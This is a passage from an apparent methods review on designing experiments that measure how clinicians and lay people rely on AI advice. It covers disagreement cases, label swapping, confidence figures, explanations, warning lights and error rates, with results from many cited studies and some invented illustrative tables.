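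Researchers disagree about whether reliance can be measured when a person's first answer already matches the advice. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it can't, since she might have kept her answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, and one of the three scoring approaches they describe leaves the four that begin in agreement unclassified. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, object that this discards information, because someone who abandons her answer after the aid agrees with it must distrust the aid a great deal. A control group that answers twice without advice would help by showing how often people change their answers on their own. If 20% of that group correct a mistake the second time, but only 2% of people do so after the aid confirms their mistake, the confirmation has done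 harm.

### When the advice contradicts the participant

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is important to count the cases where the advice and the expert disagree. In the study, 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI model, including its natural errors. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

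Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference answer. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert moved their estimate to the AI's side of 25%. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, since experts gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 cases. That is similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. But experts could make this mistake only when they were right and the AI was wrong, and the 560 also includes cases where the two agreed or the AI was right. The rate among cases where the mistake was possible must therefore be higher, but the paper doesn't give the number of those cases.

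Without that number, the 29 and the 38 don't show whether the experts chose well. The next table gives two invented sets of conflicts, each of which would produce both figures.

| | Expert right, AI wrong | Right answers given up | AI right, expert wrong | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts choose well | 190 | 38 (20%) | 58 | 29 (50%) |
| Experts choose badly | 58 | 38 (66%) | 190 | 29 (15%) |

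Pathologists switched their answers in 67 of 560 assessments. The researchers conclude that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was right. That may be true, but the number of switches can't establish it, because the AI may not have contradicted them often.

The 25% line can also make an improved estimate count as a harmful switch. If the true figure is 26%, an expert who first says 45% and then settles on 24% after seeing the AI's 20% has cut her error from 19 points to two, yet she counts as misled by the AI. Such near misses can't explain all 38 harmful switches, since the final estimates in those were about 24 points off on average. Over the whole study, however, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when they had plenty of time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had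 ten seconds.

Some of the 67 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same figure, and nobody in the study repeated the task without AI to show how often experts' estimates cross the line by chance. A designer who copies this study should add a group that does, and report the number of conflicts in each direction.

The participants' experience affects which conflicts are most revealing. In the pathology study, more experienced experts moved less towards the AI's estimates. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* describes earlier research in which professional forecasters gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. It also reports that novice radiologists were more easily misled by wrong advice. A test set would therefore overstate how appropriately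 experts rely on the AI if the AI were wrong in every conflict, and would do the same for novices if it were always right.

### When participants see a second opinion

Researchers seldom stage an open disagreement between an AI and a person. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, searched for empirical studies of AI advice that involved risk, uncertainty or conflicting information, and found six that met their criteria. One compared AI advice with human advice, another deliberately introduced AI errors, and the rest mostly concerned what makes people trust an AI. The review concludes that experimenters rarely manipulate conflict explicitly, and even more rarely measure how people's reliance changes after it.

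Six studies are too few to say how rare this is across the field. Fike and colleagues call their review focused rather than systematic, and they excluded some kinds of study, including those that dealt only with clinical workflow. They also missed at least one experiment that stages this conflict, though with low stakes.

In that experiment, Lu and colleagues had 428 people recruited online decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which was right for 15 of the reviews. Most participants also saw an answer from another person. To get these second opinions, the researchers first had 34 people judge the reviews without AI, then picked three whose answers matched the AI's 77% of the time, three whose answers matched about half the time, and three whose answers matched 30% of the time.

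Second opinions made participants less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Both reductions tended to be larger when the second person disagreed with the AI more often.

How the researchers chose these people helps explain the result. Those who seldom agreed with the AI contradicted it on an average of 14 of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong about only five, so in at least nine of those 14 conflicts the AI was right and the person was wrong. A participant who took each disagreement as a sign of an AI error would have been misled most of the time. Lu and colleagues also say that second opinions likely didn't help more because they often contradicted correct AI answers. A designer can avoid this by choosing second opinions based on who is right in each conflict, as well as how often the two sources disagree.

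### When the AI corrects an expert

Sometimes the person who receives the advice can't check it. For example, a patient who hears that a computer has corrected her doctor has to decide how much to trust each. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half of the conditions, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser failed to notice at first. The correction then came from a rule book, from an AI that the adviser consulted, or from an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

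The adviser's error lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again. But trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the error. Whether the adviser had asked for the AI's help also made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction shows people both that the process can recover from a mistake and that the human expert needed correcting. Participants seem to have responded mainly to the fact that the expert needed correcting.

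In the group's follow-up, reported in September, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. The technician made either two errors or none, and every scan ended successfully. The researchers analysed the results together with those from the 157 students. Across both settings, the expert's errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI.

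The one difference between the two settings was in ratings of expertise. In the medical video, people rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when an AI checked the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked the AI to check, and 4.6 when there was no AI. In course planning, the three ratings were nearly equal. The researchers did not establish why the settings differed.

People may still give an AI some credit for being right. Only 109 of the students had an AI to rate, so the first study could have missed a small increase in trust. In the follow-up, Kim and colleagues point out that they did not test whether errors affected trust in the human more than trust in the AI. A significant effect on one but not the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

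The AI was never wrong in either experiment, which is the more serious limitation for someone designing reliance tests. Participants never saw it raise a false alarm. They also never had to take sides, because the adviser or technician always accepted the AI's correction.

The course-planning task could test reliance with a small change. The adviser could insist that the course is allowed while the AI says it isn't, and the student could check the rule book before deciding whom to follow. The AI would be right in half of these disputes and the adviser in the other half. Researchers could then compare the students' trust ratings with what they did.

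### When the aid's own sources disagree

An aid that combines several kinds of information may also reach a different conclusion from each kind. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, November 2026). An AI gave one verdict from the photographs, one from the technical details and a combined verdict from both. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and the other half saw all three. Three car experts set the reference answers.

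The researchers built a pool of 64 listings with equal numbers of reasonable and excessive prices. The photographs and the details supported the same verdict in half of the listings and opposite verdicts in the other half. The combined verdict was correct for exactly three-quarters of the listings in each half, so it was no more likely to be correct when the photographs and details agreed.

| Photographs and details | Separate verdicts | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
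|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agree | Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagree | Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When participants could see that the two verdicts agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. Participants may have been reasonable to find agreement convincing, because outside the experiment two sources that agree are often more likely to be right, and nobody told them that this didn't hold here. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. The figures for wrong advice are based on only eight listings with agreement and eight without.

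Because the advice was equally accurate in both halves, any effect of showing the verdicts must come from how people interpreted them. This design is a good model for conflict cases, but it doesn't transfer directly to an aid and a human expert. Suppose a set has 16 yes-or-no questions, with eight agreements and eight conflicts, and the aid is right six times in each group. In the agreements, the expert is also right six times. In the conflicts, the expert is right only the two times the aid is wrong. The expert is therefore right on eight of the 16 questions, which is no better than guessing.

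The alternative is to make the aid right in four of the eight conflicts and the expert right in the other four. If both are right in seven of the eight agreements and wrong in the other, each gets 11 of the 16 questions right. Agreement then does predict correctness, as it usually would at work, and participants can't do well in the conflicts by always backing the same side. This set could also test whether people use disagreement as a warning when it predicts errors, a question Mishra and colleagues can't answer.

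### Swapping the labels

When participants side with a senior doctor against an AI aid, they may have found the doctor's reasoning better, or they may have deferred to the doctor's title. Researchers can separate these explanations by swapping which opinion is attributed to the doctor and which to the aid, without changing the wording of either. The results below are invented.

| Version | Opinion labelled "AI system" | Opinion labelled "senior doctor" | Participants who chose once a day |
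|---|---|---|---|
| A | Once a day | Every 12 hours | 60% |
| B | Every 12 hours | Once a day | 80% |

The correct answer in both versions is once a day, and on average 70% of participants chose it. The labels caused the 20-point gap between the versions. Researchers who ran only version B would report that 80% of clinicians caught the aid's error, when some of them had merely agreed with the doctor.

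In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, each physician saw only one label, because the researchers worried that people who saw both would adjust their ratings to fit what they already thought of AI. A conflict case has to show both labels, so researchers can't prevent the problem this way. They can reduce it by recording which dose people prescribe rather than how highly they rate each source. They should also give both sources the same performance record, as Gaube and colleagues did, or swapping the labels will measure the effect of the record as well as the label.

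The content of a second opinion may matter more than its stated source. Lu and colleagues repeated their film review experiment with 516 people and told some of them that the second opinion came from another AI instead of a person. The effects were similar. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also includes data in which advice moved people's estimates by similar amounts whether it was labeled "human" or "AI". Neither result rules out that people would defer to a named senior doctor, who has a rank that an anonymous internet user lacks.

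A label can also clash with the style of the text. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote financial advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendations the same. They showed it to 285 American adults with the correct label, a wrong label or no label. People rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten questions, and on eight of ten without a label. If a study compared real AI text with real expert text, an apparent preference for human experts could therefore be a preference for their writing style.

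The AI-style advice seemed to benefit most from a change of label. Ratings of its quality rose by about half a standard deviation when it appeared under the planner's name instead of no name, though Kapadia and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which also studied financial advice, found no sign that the effect of style depended on the label. A designer who can test only one style should write both opinions in the same plain wording. In both studies, people judged the advice and said how much they would trust and follow it, so the results don't show whether style changes actual decisions.

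*Learning from an Unknown DGP* raises the deeper objection that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so a human adviser whose opinions match an AI's isn't typical. If a senior doctor's name is put on an error that only an AI would make, participants may doubt the doctor or the study. Label swapping measures how a name changes people's response to a given text. To learn how clinicians respond to real colleagues, researchers need real opinions, which they can collect in advance as Lu and colleagues did.

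Swapping labels also has no effect if participants don't notice the labels. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies in written comments, 82% to 88% of participants in four of the five conditions correctly reported what they had been told about the source, and the share was lower in the fifth. If about one person in eight misses the label and is unaffected by it, a true effect of 20 points will be measured as 17 or 18. In a conflict case, the check for whether participants noticed the labels should ask which source recommended which dose, because a participant who mixes up the sources will seem to have sided with the one she meant to reject.

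## Showing confidence and explanations with the advice

Many aids accompany their recommendation with an explanation or a confidence figure, which is the system's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Either addition changes what a case tests. Suppose the aid wrongly recommends 65 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours for the woman with weak kidneys and shows "Confidence: 95%" beside the dose. A clinician who accepts it may have assessed the dose herself or relied only on the confidence figure. If the figure were 40% and she rejected the dose, researchers couldn't tell whether she had noticed the kidney result or only reacted to the low figure.

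### Four combinations of advice and confidence

In matched cases, right advice is shown with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence. Crossed cases reverse this. The table shows how two imaginary clinicians respond. One checks every dose against the patient's record and ignores the confidence figure. The other never opens the record and accepts any dose shown with high confidence.

| Advice | Confidence | Clinician who checks | Clinician who follows the figure |
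|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day (right) | 95% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Every 12 hours (wrong) | 40% | Rejects | Rejects |
| Once a day (right) | 40% | Accepts | Rejects |
| Every 12 hours (wrong) | 95% | Rejects | Accepts |

If confidence always tracks correctness, the test set contains only matched cases, and both clinicians answer every case correctly, however many they see. On crossed cases, the first clinician gets everything right and the second gets everything wrong.

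A clinician who has no way to check a dose should go by the confidence figure if answers shown with 95% confidence are right 95 times in 100. Crossed cases fairly test whether people check the advice only when the record contains a fact that exposes the error, as the clearance of 25 does here, and reviewers who have been warned can find it.

Confident errors are also realistic. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* quotes Mahmud Omar, a research scientist at Mount Sinai, who points out that an unsure doctor will hedge or order another test, while a language model gives a wrong answer "with the exact same confidence as the right one". Wording conveys confidence even when the screen shows no confidence figure, so "give 65 mg" and "consider 65 mg" are different test cases. A designer who varies the confidence figure should keep the wording the same.

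### Do people follow the number?

In an early experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered alone, then chose between their own answer and a model's. Half saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Separately, half saw the model's prediction before choosing, while the others chose without seeing it.

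Participants who saw confidence figures chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. The pattern was about the same when the prediction was hidden. Those participants couldn't check the prediction, so they must have relied on the figure and on how sure they were of their own answer. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern trust calibration, which is a fair name if the figure is accurate, but participants can show it without checking anything.

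Showing the model's confidence figures didn't make final decisions more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. The cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people. When a low confidence figure led participants to keep their own answers, those answers were usually no better than the model's.

Because the model's confidence was accurate, the experiment contained few confident errors. Each participant saw eight cases in which confidence was between 90% and 100%. An accurately confident model is wrong in about one in 20 such cases, so the average participant saw fewer than one such error.

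In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) set out the four combinations and deliberately created crossed cases. Participants played a betting game in which they saw a question with an AI's answer and confidence, bet up to ten cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned the result. The questions were about invented events, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had only the confidence figure to guide them.

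One group saw 60 questions for which the AI's confidence figure was a useful guide. Another group saw ten such questions, then five that the AI got wrong with high confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. The second group bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. Five right answers given with low confidence reduced bets less than five confident errors did. A single confident error had no clear effect.

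This experiment shows how people learn to follow a confidence figure and how they stop, but it can't show whether people check the advice, because the players couldn't. It also suggests that crossed cases could change how participants treat the figure in later cases. However, the players learned the truth after every bet. In a test without feedback, only clinicians who catch a confident error will find out that the figure can mislead.

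In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles that they could work out for themselves. People answered first alone and then with a simulated AI's answer, which was right for ten of the puzzles. Each AI answer was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Eight cases were matched, seven were crossed and five had the medium label. The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the matched cases but by only two on the crossed ones.

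The researchers suggest that participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match, but anyone who simply followed the labels would also have gained on the matched cases and not on the crossed ones. Participants did rate the AI as slightly more useful on matched cases (2.21 out of 4, compared with 2.09), but the labels could explain this too. Ratings averaged 2.48 with high confidence and 1.87 with low, so matched cases would get better ratings if more of them had the high label, even if nobody sensed a mismatch.

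The paper also reports that people were more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, and when it was high. When the advice is wrong, the miscalibrated cases are the high-confidence cases, so both comparisons give the same automation bias score (0.46) and count as only one piece of evidence.

Every participant saw each puzzle with the same label and in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the results, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. A better design shows every participant the same patient and the same advice, but with a high confidence figure for some, a low one for others and none for the rest. The group without a figure is needed to tell whether a high figure makes people accept advice more often, a low one makes them accept it less often, or both.

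Confident advice may also make people more confident in their own answers. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026), participants' average confidence was 63% both after right advice and after wrong advice given with high confidence, but they were right 53% of the time after the right advice and 40% after the wrong advice. After wrong advice given with low confidence, they were 56% confident and right 45% of the time. The three kinds of advice came with different scenarios, so the comparison is only descriptive. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence differed by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale between high and low AI certainty, and by about half as much between right and wrong advice.

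Studies differ on how much an AI's stated confidence influences people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), it only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation.

### Writing the explanation

An explanation can give a sound reason for right advice, make wrong advice sound convincing, or expose the error. Here are invented examples for the woman with the clot:

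| Dose | Explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day (right) | Her clearance is 25, so more frequent doses would build up. | Supports the right dose |
| Every 12 hours (wrong) | She weighs 65 kg, and 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours is the standard treatment for a leg clot. | Makes the wrong dose sound convincing |
| Every 12 hours (wrong) | She weighs 65 kg, and this dose assumes that her kidneys work normally. | Exposes the error |

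Everything in the second explanation is true, but it doesn't mention the patient's kidneys. The third specifies which result to look up, which makes the error easier to find. If the clinician catches the error with the third explanation but not with the second, the aid has helped her check, and researchers shouldn't assume she would have checked unprompted.

Explanations, like confidence figures, can reveal whether the advice is right. If explanations for right advice always include the patient's results and those for wrong advice are always vague, a participant can do well by accepting whatever sounds specific. That is why the misleading explanation above mentions the woman's weight. The designer should keep length, tone and detail similar across versions, and should give some right advice a poor explanation, such as "once a day is more convenient". Fregosi and colleagues describe earlier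 research in which incoherent explanations led people to disregard correct advice.

Each case also needs a version with no explanation. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants made appropriate decisions 61.8% of the time with the combined verdict alone, 63.9% with an explanation, and 66.9% when they also saw the separate verdicts on photographs and details. The improvement came from participants following correct advice more often. The researchers found no clear change in how often participants rejected wrong advice, so the additions seem to have made the AI more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot.

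### Fluent explanations for wrong diagnoses

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on explanations, with 623 laypeople in one part and 153 primary care physicians in the other. Each layperson judged whether 12 skin images showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every image with and without an AI, which was right about ten and wrong about two.

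The AI's mistakes were real errors made by an image model the researchers had trained. They gave each diagnosis, right or wrong, to GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, and asked it only to write a justification. This is a practical way to get a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. Some participants saw these justifications. Others saw a heat map of the regions the image model had used, similar images with the same diagnosis, or just the prediction and its confidence.

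| Shown to laypeople | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes the lead author, who gives the figures in the last row as "about 13%" and "about 21%". These are percentage points of accuracy, since a gain of 13.4 points on ten images and a loss of 21.1 points on two average out to the overall gain of 7.7 points that the paper reports.

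These effects also come from comparing the whole AI system with no AI. Most of each effect appeared when people saw only the prediction and its confidence. The written explanation accounts for the rest, about five points of the gain and six or seven of the loss. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss from the explanation at 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so it may be quite small.

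The explanations tended to apply real criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present, such as a slight difference between the two halves of a mole. They rarely invented signs of disease. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A designer who wants a realistic misleading explanation should therefore exaggerate a real finding rather than make one up.

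The physicians had the harder task of typing in their own diagnoses for images of many different skin conditions. Their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and AI help raised that by about 21 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy, and the researchers conclude that expertise protected them. But their accuracy without AI was so low that wrong predictions could not have reduced it much.

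The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. The comparison is useful because both groups did the same task, but someone who ignored the AI and made her own mistakes on every image it got wrong would also count as deferential. Students make more mistakes of their own, which could explain some of the difference.

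The physicians' resistance may also depend on when they see the advice. Among those who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came before their own diagnosis. However, the experiment split 153 physicians across eight versions, or about 19 per version, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, compared correct and misleading explanations with none at all. EndoAI (2026) gives the results for their 111 medical students:

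| Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 |

Misleading explanations more than halved students' accuracy, while correct ones made no significant difference. Both raised students' confidence by about the same amount. If researchers had tested only correct explanations and asked students how sure they felt, the explanations would have looked helpful.

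### Several signals at once

Real products may show several signals that disagree. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of display in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 British adults, who were not recruited for medical expertise, an AI's assessments of skin lesions, as a consumer app might. Each assessment had a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike the model's training images.

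The researchers built five sets of 15 cases. Each set included a confident right prediction, a confident wrong one and a very unconfident one, plus one case for each way the signals could conflict. In one conflict, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the heat map fitted the outline experts had drawn, but the reliability score was 11. They chose the remaining cases at random, except that every set had to contain both kinds of right answer and both kinds of error. A designer can use the same method to ensure that important combinations appear in an otherwise natural sample.

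Participants also received one of five introductions to the AI. Some saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group learned that blurring or rotating an image could change the result. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw affected their trust calibration far more than the introduction did. For ratings of individual cases, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration on average, and the introduction added about 3%.

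That comparison probably exaggerates the influence of the cases. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance, and most of their performance measures differed from set to set. If everyone had given every prediction 70 out of 100, the distances would still have varied between sets. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction added nearly as much, 5.4%.

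Trust calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases. Unlike the players in the betting game, participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. They also only rated the predictions and made no decisions about the lesions, so the results are about trust rather than reliance.

### When the warning light is wrong

A designer can also add a signal meant to make people more careful, but general warnings may not be enough. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of health chatbots lowered people's trust in them but didn't change how confident people were about deciding when to rely on them.

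*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a general warning combined with a warning for each case. Qazi and colleagues, who had run the earlier trial of flawed ChatGPT suggestions, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

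According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three were 100% confident.

The physicians may have taken a red light as a reason to check the case, or they may have rejected whatever was red. Both responses would raise scores if the lights were mostly accurate. An average over all six cases can't distinguish them, and neither group saw lights that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the light and how much from the accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both. The wording of such a figure may matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) examined this by telling some students that an AI was "20%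 wrong", others that it was "80% correct" and the rest nothing.

The deliberate errors may also have made the light look better than it would in a hospital. The three models rated text that someone had altered to be wrong, and they might rate a natural error more highly because a similar model produced it. One of them was GPT-5.1, the model family behind the recommendations, so it could easily make the same mistakes as ChatGPT and help turn the light orange or green.

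To learn what a wrong light does, researchers need cases in which red appears beside right advice and green beside wrong advice. These invented results show what they could find:

| Traffic light | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| Accurate | 90% | 75% |
| Misleading | 60% | 25% |

A trial with only accurate lights would show a gain of 10 points when the advice is right and 25 when it is wrong. But a misleading light causes a loss of 20 points when the advice is right and 25 when it is wrong. The light therefore helps with right advice only if it is accurate more than two-thirds of the time, since two gains of 10 points cancel one loss of 20. It helps with wrong advice only if it is accurate more than half the time. A hospital could compare these thresholds with how often the light is accurate on the aid's correct advice and on its natural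 errors.

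## Setting the number, mix and order of cases

Once the cases are written, the designer must decide how often the aid should be wrong, how many cases of each type to include and in what order to show them. The designer must also decide whether to tell participants the right answers as they go, and what to tell them about the aid beforehand. Each choice can change the results, even if every case is well written.

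### Half the advice wrong, in a fixed order

Choudhury and colleagues wrote 42 cases, divided them into two series of 21, and randomly assigned each of the 68 clinicians to one series. Each series had 11 wrong recommendations and began with four right ones followed by two wrong ones. After the eighth case, the order of right and wrong recommendations differed in places between the two series. The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

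For each patient, the clinician accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated her trust in it. She then learned whether the recommendation was correct. She won ten points for accepting correct advice or rejecting incorrect advice, and lost ten otherwise.

| | Series A (no time limit) | Series B (45 seconds per case) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 185 of 374 (49%) | 189 of 374 (51%) |
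| Right advice rejected or left unanswered | 52 of 340 (15%) | 60 of 340 (18%) |
| Average trust at case 1 (out of 7) | 5.04 | 4.80 |
| Average trust at case 5, the first wrong advice | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| Average trust at case 21 | 3.21 | 4.32 |
| Clinicians with over ten years' experience | 38% | 74% |

Over the whole session, trust fell gradually in series A and stayed roughly level in series B. The cause can't be determined because the two series differed in their patients, later sequences and time limits. By chance, series B also had far more experienced clinicians.

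Within each series, each wrong recommendation always appeared with the same patient and in the same position. Clinicians trusted the AI about half a point less on cases they found difficult. If the cases with wrong advice were also the difficult ones, clinicians would have trusted the AI less on them whatever it recommended.

The drop at case five appeared in both series, with a different patient in each, so one unusual patient probably didn't cause it. But case five followed four correct recommendations in both series, so the results don't show how clinicians would have reacted to an error in the first case.

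When both series returned to right advice at case 17, 53 of the 68 clinicians (78%) accepted it, not far below the 84% average for right advice. This suggests that the errors didn't simply put people off the AI.

Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend counterbalancing, that is, showing different participants different versions of the same case, or the same cases in different orders. If half of the clinicians had seen each patient with right advice and half with wrong advice, and the order had varied, the effect of the advice would have been much easier to separate from the effects of the patient and the order.

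### How often the aid should be wrong

Across both series, 66% of decisions were appropriate. That figure depends heavily on the error rate, the share of cases in which the aid is wrong. The clinicians accepted 83.5% of right recommendations and rejected 50% of wrong ones. If they did the same with an aid that was wrong in 5% of cases, their share of appropriate decisions would be

0.95 × 83.5% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 82%

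A clinician who accepted everything from that aid would score 95%.

| Error rate | Same behaviour as these clinicians | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 52% (the actual set) | 66% | 48% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 82% | 95% |
| 1% | 83% | 99% |

If less than about 25% of the advice is wrong, these clinicians would make fewer mistakes by accepting all of it than by checking each recommendation. However, that comparison treats every mistake as equally bad. If 5% of the advice is wrong, checking 100 recommendations would lead them to accept 2.5 fewer wrong ones but reject about 16 right ones. Checking would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

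The table also assumes that clinicians would behave the same way at every error rate, but they probably wouldn't. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites older research in which people detected more failures when an automated system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the job by hand.

People also tend to miss rare things. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed an average of 51.1% of targets when targets made up 10% of the items. The annotators received no AI advice, so this is only indirect evidence about clinicians checking an aid, but a good aid's wrong recommendations are also rare targets.

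In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the error rate. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five of the attempts failing. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

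If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, the chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids fell with the value, but by six cents where the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, though, and may have doubted their instructions as well as the tool. A bid also shows only whether someone wants to use the tool, not whether they would check what it produces.

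Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, built a simulation on a similar finding. In the experiments that supplied its data, lay people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model, and their agreement with the model rose by only two or three percentage points for every ten points of accuracy. Tajima estimates how often decisions go wrong as

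error = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

If people follow 80% of the advice and 95% of it is right, for example, the formula puts wrong decisions at 4%. It is convenient, but it assumes people follow right and wrong advice equally often, and the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study did not. It also leaves out the mistakes people make by rejecting right advice.

So if errors became rare, clinicians would probably accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. If they accepted 70% of wrong recommendations and rejected only 5% of right ones at a 5% error rate, about 92% of their decisions would be appropriate. That is well above the 82% in the table, although they would catch fewer of the aid's errors.

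Researchers usually give the aid a higher error rate in the test than it has at work, because matching a low rate takes too many cases. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time, each participant needs 120 cases to meet six errors. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the 40 test cases had wrong advice, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as far above the rate of systems in clinical use. The review also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined a set chosen to contain extra AI errors. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. If readers relax further when errors are rare, the loss in ordinary screening could be even larger.

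Too many errors can make reasonable distrust look like under-reliance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an automated aid than without one if it is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time. If half the advice in a set is wrong, a participant who decides after ten cases that the aid is useless is correct. But if she then ignores it, the researchers will record under-reliance every time it is right.

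An error rate of about 25% is a reasonable compromise because it gives each participant several errors without making the aid worthless. Researchers who need to predict behaviour at a much lower rate can run two groups, one with six errors in 24 cases and the other with two. The second group's two errors also appear in the first group's cases, at the same points. If the second group catches those two errors less often than the first, the main results probably understate over-reliance at work.

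### How many cases of each type

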